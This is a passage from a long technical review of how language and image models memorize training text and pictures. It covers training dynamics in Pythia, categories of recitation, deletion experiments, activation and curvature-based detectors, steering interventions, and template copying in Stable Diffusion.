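Examining a finished model shows where stored text affects the output, but not how the model came to store that text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, September 2026) followed passages through the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, the study used 32 memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data and 32 that occurred five times or fewer. Two control groups of 32 passages each had similar numbers of copies in the training data, but the model had not memorized them.

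Training changes the weights in many small updates, each of which can raise or lower the model's loss on a passage. (Loss measures how badly the model predicts the text.) Eichin and colleagues split the effect of each part of an update into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on that passage responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower that loss fastest, so it runs from −1 to 1. If the sensitivity is 2, the update size 0.1 and the alignment 0.3, the loss falls by their product, 0.06. If the alignment is −0.3, the loss rises by 0.06 and the model forgets a little of the passage.

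In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, memorization began within the first 1% of training. The loss on frequent memorized passages separated from the loss on the controls after 256 steps, and the loss on rare ones after 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, almost double the rate for the controls. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around the same time. So the model memorized texts while it was still learning English.

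An update from a memorized passage also helped that passage more than an update from a control passage helped the control. The alignment between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for controls. Updates from other training data had negative alignment with the frequent passages for most of training, which means they were overwriting what the model had stored. Their alignment with the rare passages stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent passages need their many copies to restore what other updates overwrite, while rare ones happen to be stored where other updates barely affect them.

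Most of this happened in the lower layers, especially in MLP blocks. To check that the weights they had identified mattered, the researchers set some of them to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing about two in every 100,000 weights, not counting the embeddings that represent the input tokens, stopped nearly all the recitations and raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1. Switching off one attention head in the first layer was almost as effective, leaving only 5 of the 32 frequent passages and 1 of the 32 rare ones intact, but it harmed performance on the control passages more. A similar search in models of 1.4 billion parameters and above found no such head, so the single "memorization head" reported in 2024 may be specific to small models.

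Pythia's developers released checkpoints but not the full state of the training algorithm, so the researchers simulated one update at each checkpoint, with the chosen passages added to the data. They also could not reproduce 10–20% of the recitations in the public list they sampled from, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. Under an exact-match definition, a passage no longer counts as memorized if even one token differs.

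### Sorting recited text from guessed text

As Pythia's list of medical abbreviations showed, a model can complete a passage exactly without having stored it. Prashanth and colleagues proposed rules for separating such cases in Pythia. They began with training passages that the model could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt, and sorted them as follows:

1. If the passage has more than five copies in the training data, the model *recites* it.
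2. If it has fewer copies but repeats a short sequence or counts upwards, the model *reconstructs* it.
3. If neither applies, the model *recollects* it.

The cut-off came from the data. Perplexity was a good indicator of whether Pythia had memorized a passage with few copies. The perplexity gap between memorized and other passages was widest at six copies and almost disappeared for very common text.

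Recitation accounted for most memorized passages in models of every size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorized passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Reconstruction barely grew, so the smallest model could continue simple patterns about as well as the largest.

The rules are based on the text and its copies, not on what happens in the model. A counting pattern that appears in six documents is classed as recited, although a model could continue it without having seen any of them. The recollected group may also include text that isn't rare, since Prashanth and colleagues noticed that it contained many legal and religious texts, which one would expect to be common. Huang and colleagues examined the rare passages that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorized and found another explanation for all of them. In 54% of cases, the text followed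 a template and the prompt supplied the variable parts. Another 21% were variants of more common text with different spacing or punctuation, 17% were repeats or ordered sequences, and 8% combined frequent patterns.

To test whether one exposure is enough for a model to recite a passage, Huang and colleagues showed Pythia 6.9B a new passage once. At best, the model then reproduced only about 12 tokens of it, or about 5 if they had shuffled the passage. The effect shrank as batches grew, and they used batches of 128 examples, while Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

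Dentan and colleagues tested whether the categories correspond to differences in the model's attention. For each 64-token passage, every attention head produces a 64 × 64 grid showing how much each token attends to each earlier one. They combined the heads in each layer and gave the combined grids to a convolutional neural network (CNN), a classifier that finds visual patterns. The CNN should be able to distinguish two categories that involve different mechanisms. If it keeps confusing them, the boundary may exist only in the definition.

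They tried 54 ways of dividing the passages, on three Pythia models, and scored each by its F1 on the hardest class, so that good results on other classes could not mask a bad one. The scheme of Prashanth and colleagues, with unmemorized text as a fourth class, scored 64.7%. Under that scheme, the CNNs recognized only two-thirds of the recollected passages and mistook many of the rest for reconstructed or recited ones. The best scheme, the three-way split into *guess*, *recall* and *non-memorized*, scored 89.0%. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but the gap remains wide after correcting for chance, with 53% for the four-class scheme and 84% for the three-class one.

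In the new scheme, a memorized passage counts as a guess if it follows a simple pattern or if its continuation shares at least half its wording with the prompt, as measured by ROUGE, a standard overlap score. Every other memorized passage counts as recalled. Most of the improvement came from ignoring the number of copies, and the wider definition of guessing contributed little. A three-class scheme with the original definition scored 87.7%, and no other scheme exceeded 83.8%. The number of copies seems to affect whether a model memorizes a passage but not how it retrieves it.

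In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, each class had a different pattern:

- For guesses, the most informative attention was in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6. It formed diagonal lines that linked the continuation to similar wording in the prompt.
- For recalled passages, it was in the last layers, especially 31 to 36, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it.
- For unmemorized text, it was in the middle layers.

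The diagonal lines resemble the attention of induction heads, partly because of how a guess is defined. If half of a continuation repeats the prompt, the model may be copying those words rather than predicting them. The classifier therefore separates recall from a mixture of guessing and input copying.

Dentan and colleagues used the layer pattern to reinterpret the rare-token head in GPT-Neo. They found that 54% of the memorized passages in that experiment were code, which is full of repetition, and concluded that the low-layer head mainly helps with guesses. This can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive text and still found memorization in the lower layers. The two results may be compatible, since Eichin and colleagues measured which weights training changes when the model stores a passage, while Dentan and colleagues used CNNs to examine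 the attention patterns that accompany its output. Low layers could store the information while high layers turn it into words, but neither team measured both weights and attention on the same passages.

The CNNs also took only attention as input, while MLP blocks, hidden states and the curvature of the loss may carry further traces of recall. Dentan and colleagues did no interventions themselves, but they cite earlier work that fits the pattern for recalled text. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal switched off attention in the last layers and reduced memorization without much harm to general performance.

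### Passages that survive deletion

All these studies start from the same evidence, that the model was trained on a passage and can complete it word for word. To test how strong this evidence is, Liu and colleagues trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether the models produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these passages exactly. The researchers deleted all of those passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and ran the test again.

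The new model still completed 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which also deleted any text that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the passages:

| Run of matching tokens that triggers deletion | Training data removed | Deleted passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the exact passage) | 0.05% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
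| 5 | 31% | 1.1% |

The kind of text that survived also changed as the filters became stricter. After exact deletion, it included the definition of dyslexia that many websites reproduce and the standard wording of pages about surnames. Liu and colleagues searched the remaining data for a handful of randomly chosen survivors under the three looser filters and found near-duplicates of every one. After the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly guessable patterns such as the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet and lists of dates. In models of this size, the team found no survivor that required more than reconstructing similar texts or continuing a recognizable pattern.

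This means that verbatim output does not prove recitation. Before the deletion, the 40% would have counted as recitations by any ordinary standard, because the text was in the training data and the model reproduced it. Yet the model could produce this text without training on those exact strings. It could produce the patterns without a stored copy. It did store the wording of the near-duplicates, but it could have learned that wording from other documents. Verbatim output can therefore be good evidence that a model has stored a text but poor evidence that it trained on a particular copy.

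The 40% applies only to passages that a model had already memorized, with continuations of just 25 tokens, and much of that text was boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same exact-deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B and found that software licences and other stock phrases were especially common among the memorized passages. A page from a novel has fewer near-copies than a software licence and is much harder to guess. Comparing the page's probability with that of similar text the model never saw also answers part of the objection.

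Fragments complicate matters less than near-copies do. In their experiments training models on damaged versions of a recent text, Liu and colleagues also cut the text into overlapping pieces and surrounded each piece with random tokens. The models mostly failed to reassemble the text from 25-token pieces, and only some succeeded with 100-token pieces. Scattered damage was much less of an obstacle. For instance, the models could often recover the original even after letters were randomly switched between capitals and lower case, which changes most of the tokens. A version with many small errors keeps the order of the whole text, and different versions have their errors in different places.

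Ordinary training data contains many copies of popular texts with typing errors, missing punctuation or small cuts, though it rarely contains hundreds of damaged copies of one recent article. A search for exact matches can miss all of these imperfect copies.

### Numbered lines of code

One passage that Dentan and colleagues examined comes from a program that draws a diagram. Each line draws an arrow between two points, from R23 to Y3, then R24 to Y4, then R25 to Y5. The passage appeared twice in the training data, and Pythia completed it exactly.

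Very little of this requires a stored copy. The fixed part of each line, including the drawing command and its brackets, is already in the prompt, so induction heads can copy it. The numbers go up by one each time, a pattern a model can learn from any numbered list. This counts as reconstruction under Prashanth and colleagues' rules and as a guess under Dentan and colleagues' rules. If the diagram had appeared in six documents, it would have counted as recitation under the older rules, even though the model would have produced it the same way.

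An investigator could check by changing the numbers. If the prompt now runs from R47 to Y7 and the model continues with R48 and Y8, it is following the pattern. If it goes back to R24 and Y4, it has stored the original. The end of the list provides another test, because the pattern could continue indefinitely. If the model stops counting exactly where the original program did and then produces the next unrelated command, it is using information that isn't in the pattern.

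A second code passage in the same study is harder to classify. It lists parts of the software system Kubernetes, one per line, and each line repeats the same long file path with a different name. The passage had five copies, so it counts as recollected under the older rules and as a guess under the newer ones. The path is easy to copy from the line above. The names are harder to predict, because alphabetical order narrows the options but doesn't determine that "core" comes right after "coordination". The model must have learned that from this file or from others like it. So most of the tokens are copied or guessed, and the few that identify the file come from the weights.

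### A sentence quoted in thousands of documents

After Liu and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained the model, it still completed some of them. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which says that in criminal prosecutions "the accused shall enjoy the right to a speedy and public trial". The remaining data contained copies of this sentence with small differences. In one, "speedy and public" was missing and "wherein" was split into two words. In another, "state" had no capital letter.

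No model could work out this wording from general English. Someone who had never read the amendment might guess that a trial should be fair, but not that the accused shall "enjoy" a right to a "speedy and public" one. Some later words are easy to predict, such as "committed" after "the crime shall have been". As with the end of the *Harry Potter* sentence, the model may store the distinctive words and predict the easy ones, but it is still reciting the sentence as a whole.

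What the model recites is much less clear. The number of copies depends on how strictly one defines a copy. A version with unusual punctuation might occur only twice, which would make it "recollected", while the standard version occurs thousands of times. The model probably learns nearly the same thing from both. As with the Gettysburg Address, it did not memorize the sentence from any single document.

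An error can help identify which copies of a text a model learned from. If a model split "wherein" into "where in" every time, that would point to copies with the same mistake. But a model trained on thousands of correct versions will usually produce the correct text, which could have come from any of them. Similarly, a model that can recite the first sentence of a famous novel may have learned it from reviews, study guides or fan sites that quote it, and may never have seen the rest of the book.

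## Detectors that read activations and weights

If recitation leaves a signature in a model's activations or weights, a detector could recognize recitation without searching the training data. The classifiers that Dentan and colleagues used to separate guessed from recalled text need a whole 64-token passage, but other detectors work on single tokens.

### A probe for recited tokens

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, built one for Pythia 1B in two stages.

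Slonski first looked for individual neurons that respond differently to recited text. Slonski collected 100 texts that the model could continue with very high confidence, including speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes. Each had a matched control, such as an unfamiliar speech of similar style and length. If the controls were random text, a classifier could succeed just by recognizing speeches and licences. Slonski labelled 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorized, and left out positions in the middle of a word because a model that has written "gira" can finish "giraffe" without remembering the passage.

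For each neuron, Slonski then calculated how far apart the two groups were:

d = (mean for memorized tokens − mean for other tokens) / pooled standard deviation

The neurons inside MLP layers separated the groups best. With a simple threshold, one neuron in layer 10 classified 99% of the tokens correctly.

The second stage needed far more labelled tokens than anyone could produce by hand, so Slonski used another neuron in the same layer to label them. The model processed 200,000 documents, about 400 million tokens. Tokens counted as memorized where the neuron stayed on the "memorized" side of its threshold for at least ten tokens in a row, and as non-memorized where it stayed on the other side for that long. Slonski trained probes on a million tokens of each kind, and they reached 99.9% accuracy.

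The same procedure produced a separate probe for repetition, meaning text the model copies from earlier in the context. This probe was also nearly 100% accurate, and it detected even inexact copies, such as a web address that contains the page's title with hyphens between the words.

### Recitation, familiarity or confidence

The 99.9% accuracy shows only that the probe's output matches the labels, which were derived from a neuron's activity. If the neuron responds to something other than recitation, the probe will make the same errors. Slonski also tested the probe on a curated set of memorized texts and look-alikes, where accuracy stayed near 100%. This is better evidence, but Slonski does not describe the set as separate from the texts used to find the neurons.

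The neuron might instead respond to confidence, because the 100 memorized texts were selected in a way that meant the model predicted them confidently. Slonski found that another neuron tracks confidence in general, with a correlation of about −0.7 between its activity and the probability of the model's top choice. To avoid choosing such a neuron to label memorized text, Slonski added examples of repetition, factual recall and simple patterns, all labelled as not memorized. This control makes confidence a less likely explanation, but it doesn't address familiarity.

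In one test, Slonski put the words "Here is a passage from the Bible" in front of speeches that the model had not memorized. On a scale from 0 to 100, the probe's average score in the first layer rose from 54 to 86. By the last layer it had dropped to 2, apparently because the model had detected that the text was unfamiliar. When five famous speeches came before the unfamiliar one instead, the score was still 25 in the last layer. The model's predictions hardly changed in either case. The score therefore partly reflects what kind of text the model is processing, at least over the first 20 or so tokens.

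Slonski also read 1,000 sequences that the neuron had labelled as memorized even though the model predicted them badly. About 79% were mostly memorized but contained a few surprising tokens, such as a new name in a standard web page. Another 18% were short disclaimers and instructions like "click here", which Slonski considered false alarms. A new probe, trained on the model's loss as well as the labels, cut the average score of the misclassified tokens from 0.91 to 0.27. But loss is low when the model's predictions are confident and correct, so this correction makes the probe depend more on confidence.

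The two probes together are useful for the problem of the pasted chorus, where the prompt and the weights both contain the text. Slonski put different versions of a memorized speech in front of the speech itself and recorded both scores in the last layer:

| Text before the speech | Memorization score | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 2.5 |
| Five versions rewritten with synonyms | 47.2 | 44.6 |
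| Five exact copies | 40.8 | 100.0 |

When the model could copy the speech, the sign of recitation weakened but did not disappear. The rewritten versions made the model worse at predicting the original, which suggests that it was partly following them instead of its memory. The remaining score of 40.8 might mean that the weights still contributed. It might also have carried over from the first copy, which the model had to recite, because famous speeches raise the score of whatever follows them.

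### Comparing a model with a less exposed one

Pythia 1B is small, and all 100 texts were well known. Some other detectors instead perform membership inference, which means deciding whether a text was in the training data. *LUMIA* (2024) uses hidden states for this, and *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention. A model can train on a text without being able to recite it, so correctly identifying a training text does not show whether the model copied or generated an output.

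Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, come closer, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compare the target model with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to the passages in question. Each token gets a score:

ω = log P_target(token) − log P_reference(token)

Suppose the target has memorized the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142." If both models give the word "is" a probability of 0.95, its score is 0. If the target gives the next digit a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, the score is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The target gives both the word and the digit a high probability, but only the digit's probability depends on training on that sentence.

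To test the score, Zhang and colleagues compared models that had trained on particular sequences with models that had not, and identified the tokens that benefited most from exposure. Scores from Pythia 2.8B predicted these tokens in Pythia 6.9B with an AUROC of 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.48, so a detector that tracked only confidence would have been useless for these tokens. Verdicts based on probabilities can also depend on the details of the test. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes three cases in which such tests gave conflicting verdicts on strings that the researchers had planted in a 7-billion-parameter model.

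The score has two drawbacks as a detector. It needs a suitable reference model, and when a commercial system's training data is secret, it is hard to know which model has had less exposure. A high score can also come from ordinary learning, such as when the target has learned more chemistry than the reference. Zhang and colleagues state that the score does not label individual tokens as memorized.

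### Switching recitation off

Zhang and colleagues developed the score to decide where to intervene. They first use it to find two directions in the model's hidden states. The *probe* direction u responds strongly at high-scoring tokens, and the *steer* direction v is one along which a change makes those tokens less likely. After that, the reference model is no longer needed. In its basic form, the method measures s = uᵀh for each new hidden state h and corrects the state only if s is large:

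h′ = h − βsv if |s| > ε, and otherwise h′ = h

β sets the strength of the correction and ε sets the threshold. A close variant of this rule reduced the share of test passages that Pythia 6.9B completed word for word from 89% to 7%, and the share for Pythia 2.8B from 53% to 7%. But it also damaged ordinary prediction, raising perplexity on other text by 50% in the larger model and 30% in the smaller one.

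The drop in recitation alone is weak evidence that the probe direction carries recitation. The researchers chose v to make the stored tokens less likely, and many kinds of disturbance will break a recitation because it needs a long series of exact predictions. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, picked features at random from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activity into many components, few of which are active at once. Adding these features to the activations of Google's Gemma, in a test of reciting the opening lines of 40 well-known books, also suppressed recitation, with little harm to the model's other abilities. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, made passages from four novels harder to extract by compressing all of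 the final hidden states, without first locating the memorized text in the model.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on small models built for testing memorization. They applied the same correction either everywhere or only where the probe response exceeded a threshold. Recitation fell to zero in both cases, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower with the selective version. Since recitation stayed at zero when the other positions were left uncorrected, the probe direction must pick out many of the positions that matter for recitation.

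The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on made-up personal records. The correction cut full reproduction from 77% to 1% when the model had seen each record three times, but only from 100% to 84% when it had seen each record eight times. On healthcare text, the correction nearly eliminated recitation but raised perplexity from about 1 to 21. Correcting only from the second large response in a row onward kept perplexity below 2, but reproduction then fell only from 91% to 60%.

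Slonski had also reported a successful intervention, which subtracted the probe's direction from the activations of Pythia 1B. When given "will one day live in a" from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, the model changed its top choice for the next word from "nation" to "house", with a probability of 22%. The loss on memorized texts rose to the level of their look-alikes, while the loss on the look-alikes barely changed. A search algorithm had tuned the strength of the intervention to produce this result, so it shows that memorized texts can be affected separately from their look-alikes in Pythia 1B, but not that the same settings would work on new text.

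### Neurons that related passages share

Even a selective intervention can affect more than its target. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) gave an early warning of this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They used two tests to compare five methods for finding the neurons responsible for one memorized passage.

In the first test, the researchers chose which weights would store the text, so they knew where it was. They used 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each definition, they picked a small random set of MLP weights and trained only those until the model had memorized it. A good method should identify the neurons attached to these weights. The best one, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still produces the definition.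 When the information was in 0.1% of the neurons, the 0.5% that Hard Concrete ranked highest included more than 80% of those neurons in three of the four models.

The second test used passages that models had memorized during ordinary training, so nobody knows which neurons store them. The researchers switched off the neurons that each method selected, then measured accuracy on the target passage and on other memorized passages. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target and 14.7 points on the other passages. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy on the other passages by only 0.2 points. The neurons selected by integrated gradients had a smaller effect on the other passages, at 4.9 points, but also on the target, at 32.3 points.

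In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also made the model forget other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, perhaps because web pages of famous quotations put them side by side. Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may be too imprecise to find the neurons for a single passage, or that the model may use the same neurons for several related passages. If the model does share neurons in this way, a signal from them might show that it is reciting an address, but not which one.

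### The curvature of the loss

If memorized passages share components, it may be easier to look for those shared components. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with a model's weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. For a memorized passage, the loss tends to curve sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights can break the exact recall. Eichin and colleagues studied a related property in Pythia 1B, the loss's sensitivity to changes in the weights, and found it was highest for recited passages with many copies. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which of their 128 passages the finished model would have memorized. Adding measures such as sensitivity and alignment to the model's loss improved the predictions, especially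 for larger models and early in training.

Measuring the curvature in every direction would take a matrix with an entry for each pair of weights. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so this matrix would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

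F is the Fisher information matrix, a standard substitute for the curvature. The vector a holds the activations entering the layer, g holds the gradients of the loss at its output, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. A computer only has to store G and A, which have 116 million entries in total in this example. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same factorization to edit models without damaging their other abilities.

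The factors also make it easy to rank directions by curvature. G has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and A has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ. Each pair of eigenvectors gives one direction in weight space, uᵢvⱼᵀ, with curvature λᵢμⱼ.

Memorized text uses the directions with the lowest average curvature over a large sample, even though these directions can be very sharp for individual passages. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 passages, and all of them depend on a direction that handles basic grammar, with a curvature of 1. The average for that direction is 1. Now suppose one memorized passage depends on a direction of its own, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999. The average for that direction is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Because different passages have different sharp directions, averaging makes each of them look flat.

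Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorized and other text activated directions of different curvature in OLMo 2 7B. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. These are averages over many passages, and the paper doesn't report how often a single passage could be classified correctly this way.

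### Arithmetic and facts

The researchers then deleted the flattest directions from three layers, keeping enough of the others to preserve 60% of the total curvature. The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the rate fell to 16.1%. A rival method trained on known memorized passages still left 60% of the quotations intact. The curvature method therefore affects something that different recited texts have in common, although the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

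Curvature may not be essential to this result. The researchers also tried singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into components by size, and deleted the smallest ones. This worked about as well in the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. In a 1-billion-parameter model it was worse on quotations, leaving 39.6% compared with 27.7% for the curvature method.

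The curvature edit harmed some abilities much more than others. The table shows how much of its original score the 7-billion-parameter model kept on each kind of task:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

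In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its reasoning matched the original model's word for word except for the final sum. On factual questions, accuracy hardly fell for common kinds, such as those about a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% for questions about companies' chief executives.

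The losses on facts make sense, because a model has to store a chief executive's name somewhere, even if it never recites a sentence about that person. The losses on arithmetic are harder to explain. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with a precise procedure that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, because their method ranks directions by how widely the model uses them, so memorized text and a specialized procedure for addition would both look flat.

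This measure therefore doesn't cleanly separate memory from reasoning, and a detector built on it could misclassify a freshly calculated sum as a recitation. The separation is clearer when researchers create the memorization themselves. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on pictures of which a tenth had random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. A similar edit reduced the share of these pictures that the classifier gave their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it gave their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%.

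### One recited token in a thousand

Even a detector that responds only to recitation would run into a problem of numbers. Slonski's probes were tested on equal amounts of memorized and other text, but recited tokens may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one output token in a thousand is recited, and that a detector is right 99% of the time on both kinds of token. In 100,000 tokens:

- 100 tokens are recited, and the detector flags 99 of them.
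- 99,900 tokens are not recited, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 999.

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tokens (9%) are recited. With 99.9% accuracy, the share would rise to half. For 90% of flags to be correct, the detector could raise at most one false alarm per roughly 9,000 ordinary tokens.

In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, Zhang and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it would respond at about one position in ten. That rate may be acceptable for an intervention that makes a small correction, but a detector with the same rate would flag about 10,000 tokens in this example, of which at most 100 could be recited.

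Errors cluster because neighbouring tokens belong to the same text, so flagging only long runs of suspicious tokens helps less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 1%, two false alarms in a row would happen only once in 10,000 times. Slonski's labelling rule required ten tokens in a row and still picked up disclaimers.

The same detector's flags are much more reliable in a passage already suspected of copying. If one token in ten is recited, 92% of its flags are correct. An investigator could find such passages by looking for text that resembles a known book, but that requires having the book for comparison, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

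## Stored images and image templates

An image model normally gives a different picture each time someone repeats a prompt. But for certain captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion returns nearly the same picture whatever random noise it starts from, and that picture is the one paired with the caption in training. This makes copying easier to notice in image models than in language models. Researchers have used such captions to look for signs of copying inside the model and for where it stores the picture.

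### Whole copies and templates

Most of this work uses a list of captions from *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023). Webster took the two million most duplicated images in LAION-2B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion v1, and ran a single denoising step on each caption. After one step, an ordinary picture is still a blur, but a copied one already has clear edges. Webster used this difference to pick the captions most likely to produce copies, generated full pictures from them, and compared those pictures with the training images.

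Some outputs matched a training image almost pixel for pixel, which is *verbatim memorization*. Others looked just as consistent across attempts but had no exact match. These were cases of *template memorization*, in which a model reproduces part of a training image, such as its layout or background, while other parts vary. For example, online shops often publish the same photograph of a room many times, changing only the colour of the carpet, and the model had learned to reproduce the room and vary the carpet.

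To find templates, Webster compared pictures only where the training versions agree:

difference = ‖m ⊙ (x − g)‖²

Here x is a training image and g is a generated one. The mask m is 1 in the shared region and 0 where the versions differ, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the carpet example, the mask hides the floor, and the generated image counts as a copy if the rest of the room differs only slightly from the training image. The method misses copies that the model has cropped or shifted, and pictures assembled from patches of many training images.

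Removing duplicate images before training, a common precaution, does not eliminate templates either. The developers of Stable Diffusion v2 did this, but pictures of the same room with a red carpet and with a grey one are different enough to pass such a filter. Webster found 71 exact copies and 45 templates in v1, compared with at most 4 exact copies and 21 templates in v2. Midjourney v4, a commercial model with secret training data, produced 2 exact copies and 8 templates when Webster tried about a hundred of the prompts by hand.

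Later papers mostly measure copying with SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a neural network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. The score for two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, so identical pictures score 1. By convention, a score above 0.7 counts as a copy. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) generated ten pictures per prompt and counted the training image as memorized if at least one of them passed 0.7. Their "memorization rate" is the share of images that pass. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, captions of verbatim-memorized images scored 0.90 on average, and other training captions scored 0.17.

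The threshold works badly for templates, because SSCD compares whole pictures and the parts that vary lower the score. Only 7% of the known template images in v1.4 passed it. When Kowalczuk and colleagues compared foregrounds and backgrounds separately, the share rose to 14% for foregrounds. That is still low for pictures that Webster had identified as partial copies.

### The gap between two noise predictions

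At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

ε(c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε(∅) is the prediction without it, and s is the guidance scale, often 7.5. In 2024, Yuxin Wen and colleagues noticed that the gap between the predictions, ‖ε(c) − ε(∅)‖, is unusually large for memorized captions. An ordinary caption such as "a cat on a sofa" fits countless pictures and pushes only gently towards any of them. A memorized caption pushes hard towards one.

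The gap became the standard detector because it needs no search of the training data and can be measured from the first denoising step. In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that memorized captions often give pictures with broken details under the default sampling method of Stable Diffusion v1. They attribute this to the guidance scale, which multiplies an already large gap and makes each step too big. Monitoring step size identified memorized captions in v1.4 with an AUROC above 0.999.

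But any memorized caption produces a large gap, whichever image it is paired with. *From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) tested the gap on 70 verbatim and 24 template images from Webster's list, with 94 other training images as controls, so the detector had to recognize memorization and not just membership in the training data. It did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 for both kinds. The researchers then gave each memorized image the caption of another memorized image. The gap's AUROC for telling the correct pairs from the swapped ones was 0.606 for verbatim images and 0.184 for templates, where 0.5 is chance.

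### Attention to the words of the prompt

The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers, in which each position in the picture attends to the prompt's tokens. The text encoder ends every prompt with a token that summarizes the whole prompt. Jie Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that attention is unusually concentrated on such summary tokens when a caption is memorized, and they reduced copying by blocking that attention.

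Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, found that this pattern holds for verbatim copies but not for templates. For verbatim copies, the end token received much more attention than in ordinary generation at every denoising step, and several other tokens had attention peaks that were often higher. For templates, many tokens had peaks, but the end token received less attention than usual in the early steps and about the usual amount later. The end-token comparison used v1.4 for verbatim copies and v2.0 for templates, so some of the difference might come from the models.

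Because no fixed token marks every copy, Zhao and colleagues looked for outliers in each prompt. They took the highest attention that any position in the picture gave to token i, called it Mᵢ, and flagged the token if

(Mᵢ − μ) / σ > 3

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the prompt's tokens. Reducing attention to the flagged tokens lowered the average SSCD of verbatim copies in v1.4 from 0.875 to 0.109, about as far as the method of Ren and colleagues did (0.113). On templates in v2.0, it lowered the score from 0.735 to 0.193, while the older method reached only 0.356. Templates in v1.4 resisted both, with scores of 0.530 and 0.602. Attention to particular tokens is therefore part of what causes a verbatim copy, but it accounts for less of the copying of templates.

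### A few heads in the early layers

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, looked at separate attention heads instead of tokens. They compared where each head attends with the prompt and with an empty prompt. For head h in layer l, the semantic-control score is

S = 1 − (Aᶜ · Aᵘ) / (‖Aᶜ‖ ‖Aᵘ‖)

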